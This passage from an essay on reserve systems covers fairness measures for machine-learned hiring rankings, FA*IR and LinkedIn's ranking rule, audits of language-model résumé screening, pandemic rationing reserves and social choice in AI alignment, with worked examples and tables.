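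The equivalent for a choice between reserves would be a table of expected admissions. Most people could probably choose correctly between a policy that gives their group 70 places and one that gives it 50 without any statistical reasoning. Real decisions would be harder, because the numbers depend on who applies and how the groups rank, and the forecast may come from an official who prefers one of the policies. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) proposes choice rules that let families check assignments to reserved places. This would help families catch an official who departs from the announced rule, but it would not tell them beforehand whether the rule will have the effect they want.

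None of the experiments recruited judges or administrators as a group, so there is no direct evidence of how well they understand reserves. They may understand them better than the public does, since they can take advice and spend longer on the question, but they may also be more prone to the error if the pattern among educated participants extends to them.

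## Tests of reserves on machine-learned rankings

In the cases so far, an exam, a lottery or officials' own criteria ranked the applicants. Many employers now rank them with a model trained on past applications to predict who would do the job well or whom a recruiter would pick. A choice rule can use this ranking like any other, but any mistakes in the scores will carry over into its selections, as they would with an unfair exam. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test the scores themselves.

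### Three measures and one equation

Suppose a model selects some applicants and rejects others, and the employer could later find out who was really qualified. There are three common ways to check whether the model treats two groups equally:

- **Calibration.** A given score means the same chance of being qualified in both groups. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that the same share of the people selected from each group are qualified. That share is the positive predictive value, or PPV.
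- **Equal error rates.** The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom the model selects, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people whom it rejects. Both must be the same in each group.
- **Equal selection rates.** The model selects the same share of each group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the first two measures with an equation, in which *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified:

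FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting the people selected from a group of *N*. The model selects (1 − FNR)*pN* qualified people and, for each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified people selected, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people in the group gives the FPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

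| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified people selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified people selected | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified person in the first group is four times as likely to get a place as one in the second. The selection rates differ too, so the third measure also fails. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

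This problem arose in practice in 2016, in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company that made COMPAS replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's analysis, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a program with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

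Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. In general, a calibrated score cannot have both the same average for reoffenders in each group and the same average for non-reoffenders in each group.

### What later work relaxed

These theorems are about exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) showed that many models satisfy seemingly incompatible measures if one tolerates small differences. How much this helps depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that the gap between two groups' base rates cannot exceed the gap in their average scores plus the gap in their average calibration errors. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, those two gaps must add up to at least 0.3, so a tolerance of 0.02 on each is far too small.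 The same tolerance would be enough to remove this conflict if the base rates were 0.22 and 0.20.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) quantifies the conflict between calibration within groups and balanced errors between groups. If a model is calibrated overall, its calibration errors within groups and its error imbalance between groups, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total. For yes-or-no outcomes, that total is proportional to the model's mean squared error, so a more accurate model has less total unfairness by these measures. Many of the corrections Elzayn and Goldin tested mostly reduced one kind of unfairness while increasing the other.

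Other papers give up part of one fairness measure. Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, find that a system can sometimes be calibrated and equalize one kind of error, but only if it randomly ignores what it knows about some people. They concede that this may be hard to accept in an individual case. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, combine calibrated scores with equal error rates in the final decisions, but the predictive values are then unequal. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same whatever the rule, and finds that equal error rates and equal predictive values can then both hold.

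None of this helps if the records are wrong. In hiring data, "qualified" often means only that a recruiter approved of someone. If recruiters rejected half the qualified candidates in a group, a true base rate of 0.4 would appear as 0.2, and a model could be perfectly calibrated to the records while reproducing the recruiters' prejudice. Selection rates don't depend on these records, so they avoid this error, but they also don't account for real differences in qualifications. The same is true of a reserve, which also counts only who is selected.

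### Where to put a group goal

An employer who wants more women selected can build that goal into the model's training, adjust the scores afterwards, or leave the scores alone and put the goal in the choice rule. (Laws such as the American ban on adjusted test scores may rule out some of these.)

Under the first option, the developer uses applicants' sex during training to bring the selection rates together. This is attractive because the finished model makes decisions without that information. However, the model can favour irrelevant traits that are associated with sex, as Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) showed in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*. They simulated an employer that had always hired on work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. When the researchers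 trained a model to equalise hiring rates without using sex as an input, it favoured long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have had under the old practice, and some long-haired men gained them.

They then tried the method on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men's and women's admission rates had been almost equal, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The other information in the files, such as country and interests, was only a weak clue to an applicant's sex. Even so, the method changed 43 students in the test data from admitted to rejected, including five women whose files resembled those of typical male applicants.

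The same study compared the hidden method with separate cutoffs for each group, applied after an ordinary model had scored everyone. Separate cutoffs keep the order within each group and, if the scores are accurate probabilities, are the most accurate method for any given pair of selection rates. If an employer must take 20 women, for example, taking the 20 with the highest scores gives the highest expected number of qualified people. In the admissions data, the gain at equal accuracy was small. Women's admission rate reached 78.3 per cent of men's with separate cutoffs and 77.6 per cent with the hidden method. But the hidden method could not narrow the gap further, while separate cutoffs could make the rates almost equal and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

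Adding the same number of points to every woman's score selects the same people as a lower cutoff for women. But it changes what the score means, and anyone who later uses the score for another purpose has to know about the bonus. For this reason, Lipton and colleagues prefer to keep the estimate separate from the decision. A minimum guarantee also keeps them separate. In effect, it sets a cutoff for each group by counting places, and the cutoffs are the same if enough women rank high anyway.

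### FA\*IR on ten candidates

A recruiter may stop reading a ranked list at any point, so reserving a share of the whole list for women does little for them if they are all at the bottom. In *FA\*IR*, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) designed an algorithm that sets, for each position in the list, a minimum number of protected-group candidates who must be ranked at or above it.

The user chooses a target share of women, for example one half, and the algorithm compares the list with a series of fair coin tosses. The list fails if, at any position, the chance of getting as few heads as there are women so far, or fewer, is 10 per cent or less. The chance of no heads in three tosses is 12.5 per cent, so the first three candidates can all be men. In four tosses it is 6.25 per cent, so the top four must include at least one woman. By the same calculation, the top seven must include at least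 two women and the top nine at least three.

The algorithm then fills the list from the top. If the next position requires another woman, it takes the highest-scoring woman left. Otherwise, it takes the highest scorer left of either sex. Here is how it would rank seven men (m1 to m7) and three women (w1 to w3).

| Position | By score | FA\*IR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m1 (95) | m1 |
| 2 | m2 (93) | m2 |
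| 3 | m3 (91) | m3 |
| 4 | m4 (90) | w1 |
| 5 | w1 (88) | m4 |
| 6 | m5 (86) | m5 |
| 7 | m6 (84) | w2 |
| 8 | w2 (80) | m6 |
| 9 | m7 (78) | w3 |
| 10 | w3 (75) | m7 |

Each woman moves up one position. If the employer interviews four people, w1 gets an interview instead of m4, but if it interviews five, the algorithm doesn't change who is interviewed. Within each sex, candidates stay in order of score. Zehlike and colleagues prove that, among lists that meet the minimums and keep this order, the algorithm's list does the least harm to the worst-treated candidate, with harm measured by how far that candidate's score exceeds the score of someone placed higher.

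A target of one half has produced a minimum of only three women in ten, because the test allows for chance. The actual minimums can be even lower. Checking every position gives a fair list many opportunities to fail, so the algorithm requires stronger evidence to fail a list at each check. It uses a significance level of about 3 per cent for a list of 40 and 2 per cent for a list of 100. Legislators who set a target of one half and rely on this software might not expect such low minimums.

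### LinkedIn's version

LinkedIn put a similar rule into the search tool it sells to recruiters, as described in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019). The target is each gender's share of all the members who match the recruiter's search. If women are 30 per cent of those members, the first *k* results must include at least 0.3*k* women, rounded down, and the rule normally stops adding women at 0.3*k* rounded up. It sets limits for men in the same way, so each gender has both a guaranteed minimum and a cap.

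With the ten candidates above, this rule would produce nearly the same list as FA\*IR. The minimums would again require a woman by position four and a second by position seven, but a third only by position ten, so m7 would stay ahead of w3.

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of users, half of whom saw the new lists.

| | Ranked by score | With the new rule |
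|---|---|---|
| Searches that met every minimum | 33% | 95% |
| Average log ratio of actual to target share in the top 100, for the worse-represented gender | −0.259 | −0.011 |

The log ratios mean that the worse-represented gender went from roughly 77 per cent of its target share to 99 per cent. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted changed significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the rule for all users of the tool. The open-source toolkit AIF360 now includes a variant of the rule, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025).

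LinkedIn changed the list rather than the model mainly for practical reasons. The same rule works with any model, and it can run last, after other software has removed unsuitable results. The company's test is good evidence that recruiters did not find the new lists less useful, but it does not show whether more women got jobs, because Geyik and colleagues did not report whom the recruiters contacted or hired.

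### An equal shortlist at eight companies

Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, studied what happens after the shortlist, using records of about 799,000 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. They trained one model to predict which applicants the recruiters had shortlisted and another to predict which of those the hiring managers had advanced. They then simulated a rule that reserves half of each shortlist for women, in jobs where most applicants were men.

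| Women's share | Applicants | Shortlist | After the manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All these jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Customer service and accounts | 38% | 50% | 47% |

The simulated managers had no bias against women, but the gain shrank because they looked for some of the same things as the screening model. When fewer women apply, the shortlist has to go further down the women's ranking than the men's, so the women on it have lower scores on average. A manager who agreed completely with the model would rank the extra women last again, and the reserve would have no effect, while one whose judgments were unrelated to the model's would hire equal numbers of women and men. The actual correlation between the managers' judgments and the model's averaged 0.43 and tended to be higher in technical jobs, where women were scarcest.

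Other fairness rules had less effect. Equalising error rates hardly changed who got through, because the models' error rates were already similar for men and women. Equalising selection rates reduced the number of women, since women in the data were more likely to be shortlisted than men. The most effective rule kept the equal shortlist but chose men and women whom the manager would probably rate about equally. It lowered the quality of the people hired only slightly, though the researchers had to invent the quality scores. They also assumed that managers would not react to the policy, for instance by doubting the women on the list.

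### Audits of language models

Employers can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge résumés. Researchers audit these models by changing only the details that indicate an applicant's group, and their results conflict.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applications, identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, and asked whether to invite each person to a phone screening. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended inviting applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points found in a well-known experiment with real employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one by 5.80 points.

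Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked a different question, about salary, and found an advantage for men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary for each version. The average for men was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher than the average for women in every combination of model and instructions. The men's and women's versions also differed in wording, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". In a smaller test where only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of four models still estimated higher salaries for men when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when it described a senior expert.

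*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) changed the job advertisement instead. Across six models, assertive wording lowered women's scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. Wording that hinted at exclusion lowered non-white applicants' scores, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. The models received an explicit label for each applicant's group, which caused most of the effect. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

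These findings are compatible, because a model could invite women to interviews more often and still suggest paying them less. But the direction of bias varies by model and task, so a single correction won't work for all of them. A two-point bonus that offset GPT-3.5's preference would have added to the opposite preference in many of its successors. A minimum guarantee is safer in this respect, because it has no effect when the group already meets the minimum.

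The audits did not add reserves to the models' rankings, so the study of eight companies remains the closest test.

Some audits are also relevant to how candidates are ranked within a group. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. When the candidates differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87 to 93 per cent of pairs and GPT-5 in 83 to 90 per cent, but Llama 3.3 70B in only 44 to 50 per cent. Most models' failures were refusals to choose, which a person could review. Newer and larger models generally did better, so today's models may make fewer of these errors. When models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they picked white men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even.

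Rewording a résumé can also change the result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that models better at recognising competence were not necessarily more consistent when a résumé described the same competence differently. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that when a model judges candidates one at a time, its scores are poorly calibrated across them. Having the model rank the whole list avoids this, but the result can depend on the order in which the candidates appear.

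### What a reserve repairs

A reserve works best against a bias that affects every member of a group equally. In the table below, three women and three men apply for four places. The second column gives their true merit, which the employer cannot see. One model takes ten points off every woman. The other takes twenty points off anyone with a career break, which only w1 has had.

| Applicant | True merit | Model biased against all women | Model biased against career breaks |
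|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| m1 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| w2 | 86 | 76 | 86 |
| m2 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| w3 | 82 | 72 | 82 |
| m3 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

On merit, the places should go to w1, m1, w2 and m2. The first model would select all three men and w1. Guaranteeing at least two places for women restores the merit selection, because w2 replaces m3. The employer doesn't need to know how many points the model takes off, but it does need to guarantee the right number of places. If it guaranteed three, w3 would displace m2, who is better. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite a 2018 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which requiring a minority candidate among the finalists can also improve the quality of hires when the selectors are biased.

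The second model selects m1, w2, m2 and w3. It leaves out w1, the best applicant, and the guarantee has no effect because two women are already selected. The usual checks don't detect the error either. Selection rates are equal, since two of the three women and two of the three men get places. w1 has no justified envy, because everyone selected has a higher model score than she does. A guarantee of three women would admit her, but she would replace m2 rather than w3.

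The short-haired women in the hiring simulation had the same problem, and so does anyone whose wording leads a language model to misread their résumé. To help them, the employer has to improve the ranking itself, for example by training the model on job performance instead of recruiters' past choices, or by having someone reread the applications just below the cutoff.

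## Points, strict priority and reserves as ways to state several values

A reserve is one of several ways to combine values that conflict. An authority can also give points for each value and add them up, or rank one value strictly above another. Suppose a clinic has ten doses of a scarce drug and wants to treat both the people at greatest medical risk and nurses, who can look after others once they recover. It could add ten points to every nurse's risk score. It could treat all the nurses first and use risk only to rank people within each group. Or it could allot six doses by risk and reserve four for the nurses at greatest risk.

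Ten nurses and ten other people need the drug. The others have risk scores of 90, 88, 86 and so on down to 72. The nurses' scores are also two points apart. The table covers three possible pools, in which the nurse at greatest risk scores 59, 77 or 89.

| Number of nurses treated | Top nurse scores 59 | Top nurse scores 77 | Top nurse scores 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Ten bonus points for nurses | 0 | 4 | 7 |
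| Nurses strictly first | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Six doses by risk, then four for nurses | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Four doses for nurses, then six by risk | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The clinic treats the same four nurses in the second pool whether it uses the bonus or the reserve, but the two rules are not equivalent. In the first pool the bonus helps nobody, and no single bonus would lead the clinic to treat exactly four nurses in all three pools. That would take a bonus of 26 to 28 points in the first pool, a bonus of 8 to 10 in the second, and a deduction of two to four in the third. Whatever bonus the clinic announces, there could be a pool in which every nurse trails ten other people by more than that bonus.

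A bonus does make a promise of its own, which is that no nurse displaces anyone whose risk is more than ten points higher. The reserve has no such limit. In the first pool, a nurse with a score of 53 gets a dose and someone with 78 does not. A points system therefore fixes the rate of exchange between the two values and lets the number of nurses vary, while a reserve fixes a minimum number and lets the rate vary. (The minimum holds only if at least four nurses apply, and the processing order affects how many more get in.)

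Strict priority for nurses gives them all ten doses in every pool. The person with a score of 90 gets none, and because there are exactly ten nurses, medical risk has no effect on who gets a dose. If the clinic instead ranks people by risk and uses nursing only to break ties, being a nurse makes no difference, because nobody in these pools is tied. Both strict orders are extreme cases of the points system. A bonus larger than the range of scores puts every nurse first, and a bonus smaller than any gap between scores only breaks ties.

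### The value that pandemic planners dropped

American health officials faced this problem when they planned how to ration ventilators. In *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) found that officials usually used a single ranking of patients to allocate every ventilator. Nineteen states based their ranking on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems and gives sicker patients higher totals.

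New York's 2015 guideline relied on that score alone and drew lots among patients in the same priority tier. Its task force had considered giving health workers priority but rejected the idea because health workers might take every ventilator in some communities, leaving none for anyone else, including children. A working group in Minnesota had abandoned priority for health workers for the same reason. Sönmez says both groups considered giving health workers extra points, but in a severe enough shortage, points could have had the same result. Either group could have capped the number of ventilators for health workers, though that would have meant giving up the single ranking.

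Several hundred hospitals began the Covid-19 pandemic with a points system that combined several values. Combining values in this way requires a common scale, which may not exist. Massachusetts, for example, scored children differently because the adult measures don't work for them, and then compared the two kinds of score in one list.

Other guidelines named a value without specifying its weight. In April 2020, Massachusetts told hospitals to give essential workers "heightened priority" but did not explain how, and a revision in October dropped the phrase. Guidelines from Pittsburgh listed both youth and essential work as tie-breakers without ranking them, so a doctor with one ventilator would have had to decide on the spot between a young patient and an older nurse.

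Pathak and colleagues trace these failures to using the same ranking for every unit. They propose dividing the units into categories, each with its own size and its own ranking. The old system is the special case with one category, which made the proposal easier to explain to doctors. A health-worker category can give health workers priority for its units without giving them priority for the rest. Another category could use a lottery open to everyone, for those who think that every patient should have some hope of treatment.

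### What follows from three requirements

The model allows the categories' rankings to be completely unrelated. Pathak and colleagues ask three things of an allocation:

- Every unit goes to someone eligible for its category.
- No unit stays unused while an eligible patient has none.
- No patient without a unit ranks above someone who received one through the same category.

By their Theorem 1, an allocation meets these requirements exactly when an authority can justify it with one cutoff per category. Everyone who meets at least one cutoff gets a unit through a category whose cutoff they meet, and nobody else gets one. In the clinic's first pool, the cutoffs are 80 for the open doses and 53 for the nurses' doses.

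Such cutoffs exist for any allocation that meets the requirements. In each full category, the lowest-ranked recipient can serve as the cutoff. A patient without a unit cannot meet this cutoff, because she would then rank above that recipient, which the third requirement rules out. A category with units left over needs no cutoff beyond eligibility, because by the second requirement every eligible patient already has a unit.

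Usually many allocations qualify. The researchers prove that deferred acceptance can find all of them if patients "apply" to categories in an order the designer chooses for each patient. The designer is free to choose because patients do not care which category their unit comes from. Many sets of orders would be hard to defend, because two similar patients might try the categories in different orders. Giving everyone the same order avoids this and has the same result as filling the categories one after another.

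Moving a category one step earlier can raise its cutoff but never lower it, because more people are still competing when the authority fills it. Pathak and colleagues prove that the group the category favours cannot gain from the move when there are at most five categories, provided that all the rankings derive from one common ranking, each patient belongs to at most one favoured group, and others may take units that the group does not need. With six categories, the group can sometimes gain.

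In their example, seven patients compete for six doses, with each dose in a different category. Patients 1, 3 and 6 in the common ranking could be nurses, 2 and 5 teachers, and 4 and 7 drivers. Two more categories favour groups with no members in this pool, so their doses go to the highest-ranked patients remaining.

| Dose | Nurses' dose filled second | Nurses' dose filled first |
|---|---|---|
| First | Spare, to patient 1 | Nurses', to patient 1 |
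| Second | Nurses', to patient 3 | Spare, to patient 2 |
| Third | Teachers', to patient 2 | Teachers', to patient 5 |
| Fourth | Spare, to patient 4 | Spare, to patient 3 |
| Fifth | Drivers', to patient 7 | Drivers', to patient 4 |
| Sixth | Open, to patient 5 | Open, to patient 6 |
| No dose | Patient 6, a nurse | Patient 7, a driver |

Filling the nurses' dose earlier gets all three nurses treated instead of two. The teachers' dose then goes to patient 5 and the drivers' dose to patient 4, so patient 6 only has to beat patient 7 for the open dose. An official could not easily foresee this from the principle that filling a group's reserve later is better for the group. Washington, DC, used six categories for vaccines in March 2021, one more than the theorem covers.

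### How hospitals and states used reserves

The first draft of the paper appeared in April 2020. Two days later, the *Boston Globe* reported that new Massachusetts guidelines gave medical staff preference for ventilators. The economists found no such preference in the scoring rule and wrote to Robert Truog, a doctor and bioethicist who had helped draft the guidelines. Truog introduced them to the bioethicist Govind Persad and to Douglas White, a critical-care doctor in Pittsburgh who had helped design the leading points system. All three came to advocate reserves, though Massachusetts never adopted one for ventilators.

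The first use came in May 2020, when White's hospital system had too little remdesivir, an antiviral drug. It ran a weighted lottery that favoured essential workers and people from hard-hit areas and also factored in whether a patient was expected to die within a year. The lottery included more than 300 patients, and Pennsylvania later recommended the method statewide. White and three of the economists also co-wrote *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023), which applies the idea to another scarce drug.

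Many more places adopted reserves for allocating vaccines, partly because the National Academies' proposal for a 10 per cent reserve influenced several states' plans. By May 2021, at least twelve states and several large cities had used a reserve. The table gives a selection from the list in *Reserve system design for allocation of scarce medical resources in a pandemic* (Pathak, Persad and colleagues, 2022).

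| Place | Start | Share of vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | October 2020 | 10% over and above for vulnerable counties, cut to 5% in December |
| Massachusetts | December 2020 | 20% over and above for vulnerable communities |
| Pennsylvania | January 2021 | 10% minimum guarantee for health workers outside hospital systems |
| Connecticut | Early 2021 | 10% over and above for vulnerable communities, then a 25% minimum guarantee |
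| California | March 2021 | 40% for the most disadvantaged quarter of communities, 20% for each other quarter |
| Richmond and Henrico, Virginia | March 2021 | 50% for people over 65, 23% for frontline workers, 23% for younger people with health conditions, 4% for others |

Connecticut's change may not have been an increase, though it looks like one. Suppose vulnerable communities had a quarter of the population and received a quarter of all unreserved doses. An over-and-above reserve of 10 per cent would then give them 32.5 per cent of the total, while the guarantee would give them only 25 per cent. The 2022 account makes a similar point with 100 intensive-care beds, 80 essential workers and 120 other patients. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, essential workers get 40 beds without any priority and 80 with strict priority. If the hospital reserves 20 beds for them, they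 get 52 beds when it fills the reserved beds last, but only 40 when it fills them first.

The right order can depend on the purpose of the reserve. Pathak and colleagues cite the legal scholars Deborah Hellman and Kate Nicholson, who argue that a reserve for disabled patients should be a minimum guarantee. In their view, American disability law aims at equal opportunity, so it calls for protecting these patients from exclusion rather than giving them an extra advantage.

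Most vaccine reserves were for places rather than people. States sent extra doses to vulnerable communities, and local authorities decided who received them. The theorems about ranked individuals therefore describe these programmes only loosely. Richmond's plan was closer to the model because it ranked people by different criteria in different categories. For example, for over-65s and frontline workers it considered the social vulnerability of their area, and for younger people with health conditions it considered insurance status.

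The Massachusetts rules for antibody treatments came closest. They told hospitals to allocate doses once or twice a day, with 80 per cent going to all patients, starting with those who were at least 65 or had a body mass index of at least 35. Hospitals were then to offer the other 20 per cent to patients from vulnerable or hard-hit areas, in the same order of risk. Lotteries broke ties, and doses that these patients did not need went to others. *Breaking Barriers*, a study of patients referred to one Massachusetts health system between December 2020 and May 2021, confirms that the system had more patients than doses and had to use the lottery.

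Sönmez reports that another Massachusetts health system increased socially vulnerable patients' access to antibodies in this way. But a reserve only helps people who reach the selection stage, so it cannot help a patient whose doctor never refers them.

This record is good evidence that officials can run reserves under pressure, but weaker evidence that reserves produced better results than other rules would have. Most accounts come from people who designed or promoted the systems, and focus mainly on the number of adoptions. By May 2023, an advisory committee in Oregon was recommending reserves for future emergencies, partly because they are easy to implement and free software is available.

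### Deriving the rule from the stated aims

The pandemic work followed a method that Sönmez calls minimalist market design. He developed it for economists who want to reform an institution that has not asked for their help. They first work out the institution's aims from its history, its documents and the people who run and use it. They then check whether the current rules serve those aims, find the feature that causes any failure, and change only that. If several repairs are possible, they explain the consequences of each and leave the decision to the officials.

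Economists often turn the aims into axioms, like the four that Sönmez and Yenmez took from the Indian Supreme Court's rulings. Their two-step rule changed only the restriction that had caused justified envy in the 1995 procedure. During the pandemic, economists still ranked patients and changed only the assumption that one ranking must cover every unit.

One reason for changing so little is that outsiders rarely know what every part of an institution is for. Sönmez cites G.K. Chesterton's advice against removing a fence before finding out why someone built it. The other reason is that officials are more likely to accept a repair that serves their own aims than a new system that serves an economist's.

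Sönmez considers it strong evidence for the method when authorities independently arrive at a solution that researchers had already derived, as India's Supreme Court did in 2020. This suggests that the researchers understood the institution's aims, but not that the aims were good. The cases also come from Sönmez himself, who invented the method and mostly discusses its successes, though he acknowledges some failures, including an early attempt to reform Turkish college admissions.

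### Choices that the axioms can hide

The philosopher and economist Zoë Hitzig has warned of a "normative gap" between what policymakers want and what designers formalise. Sönmez replies that no gap arises if only one rule satisfies the stakeholders' goals, and that otherwise the designer should present a representative list of options. The first part of this reply assumes that the axioms state the goals correctly, which a uniqueness theorem cannot establish because it starts from the axioms.

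Under Indian law on overlapping guarantees, much can depend on how a rule defines filling a guaranteed place. The rules of Sönmez and Yenmez and of Aygün and Turhan each select the strongest candidates under their own way of counting people towards guarantees, but they can protect different numbers of disabled people. A written definition at least gives critics something specific to object to, which the phrase "heightened priority" did not.

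The pandemic axioms carry less of this risk because they are weak. They leave open the categories, their sizes, their rankings and the processing order. But officials may choose among the many permitted rules without understanding the differences, as the people in the experiments on reserves did.

Stated aims can also be unjust. Sönmez restricts the method to aims that officials can discuss publicly, and concedes that it may be unsuitable for an institution whose mission has serious flaws. But requiring aims to be public is a weak safeguard. Alabama's published plan of March 2020 described people with severe mental disabilities as "unlikely candidates for ventilator support", and the state withdrew it only after a backlash. A designer who had taken that plan as a statement of the institution's mission would have produced an efficient way to exclude these people. Someone has to judge the aims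 before applying the method, which offers little help with that judgment.

Axioms are more useful when the aims contradict each other, as the limits on OBC marks did in India. They can be used to prove that no rule satisfies every demand and to identify an applicant pool in which the conflict appears, but not to determine which demand a court should drop.

### Where the shares come from

With a reserve, the clinic doesn't have to decide how many points of medical risk a nurse's job is worth. But it still needs a reason to reserve four doses for nurses rather than three or five. In its first pool, the fourth reserved dose goes to a nurse with a score of 53. If the clinic moved that dose to the open group, it would go to someone with a score of 78. So by reserving four doses, the clinic implicitly puts the nurse ahead of the person with 78, although it chooses the number before knowing who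 they are.

The American vaccine plans reserved different shares of doses for disadvantaged areas. The National Academies proposed 10 per cent and Massachusetts chose 20. California's plan reserved twice as many doses per person for the most disadvantaged quarter as for the other three, if the four quarters had equal populations. A group's share of the population can justify guaranteeing it at least a proportional share of doses. The size of any boost beyond that needs a further basis, such as how much more often people in the group die of the disease.

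Supporters of reserves regard the open number as an advantage. Pathak and colleagues argue that competing groups can bargain over category sizes and adjust them as evidence arrives. This seems right politically, since people who will never agree on how to compare a nurse's claim with a sicker patient's may still accept a split of six doses and four, and anyone can later check whether the clinic kept to it. However, the agreed split only gives them a way to live with their disagreement. It can also be a bad deal for a group that had little say in it or misunderstood how the reserve would work.

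### Values for AI systems

Some researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, also ask how to combine conflicting values. Developers often train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and many methods reduce these choices to a single numerical reward. Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use the theory of collective decisions to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it.

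*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) shows that standard ways of learning a reward can violate basic axioms, such as the requirement that an answer everyone prefers to another be ranked above it, and presents rules that do better. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) finds that when users' preferences differ, common training methods can leave average satisfaction well below the best achievable level.

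*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest parallel to a reserve. It proposes a model whose answers match the distribution of views in a population, so that a view held by 30 per cent of people appears in about 30 per cent of answers. It also proposes a model that presents the whole range of reasonable views in a single answer.

Neither proposal divides places among ranked claimants. A reserve needs a countable supply of places, people who want them, and a ranking of those people for each value. An AI system that schedules hospital appointments has all three, so the comparison of points, strict priority and reserves applies directly. Most decisions a general-purpose system makes don't have that form. If a user asks whether a lump might be cancer, the system cannot give six tenths of its reply to honesty and four tenths to kindness. Being honest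 in six conversations out of ten would not help the people in the other four.
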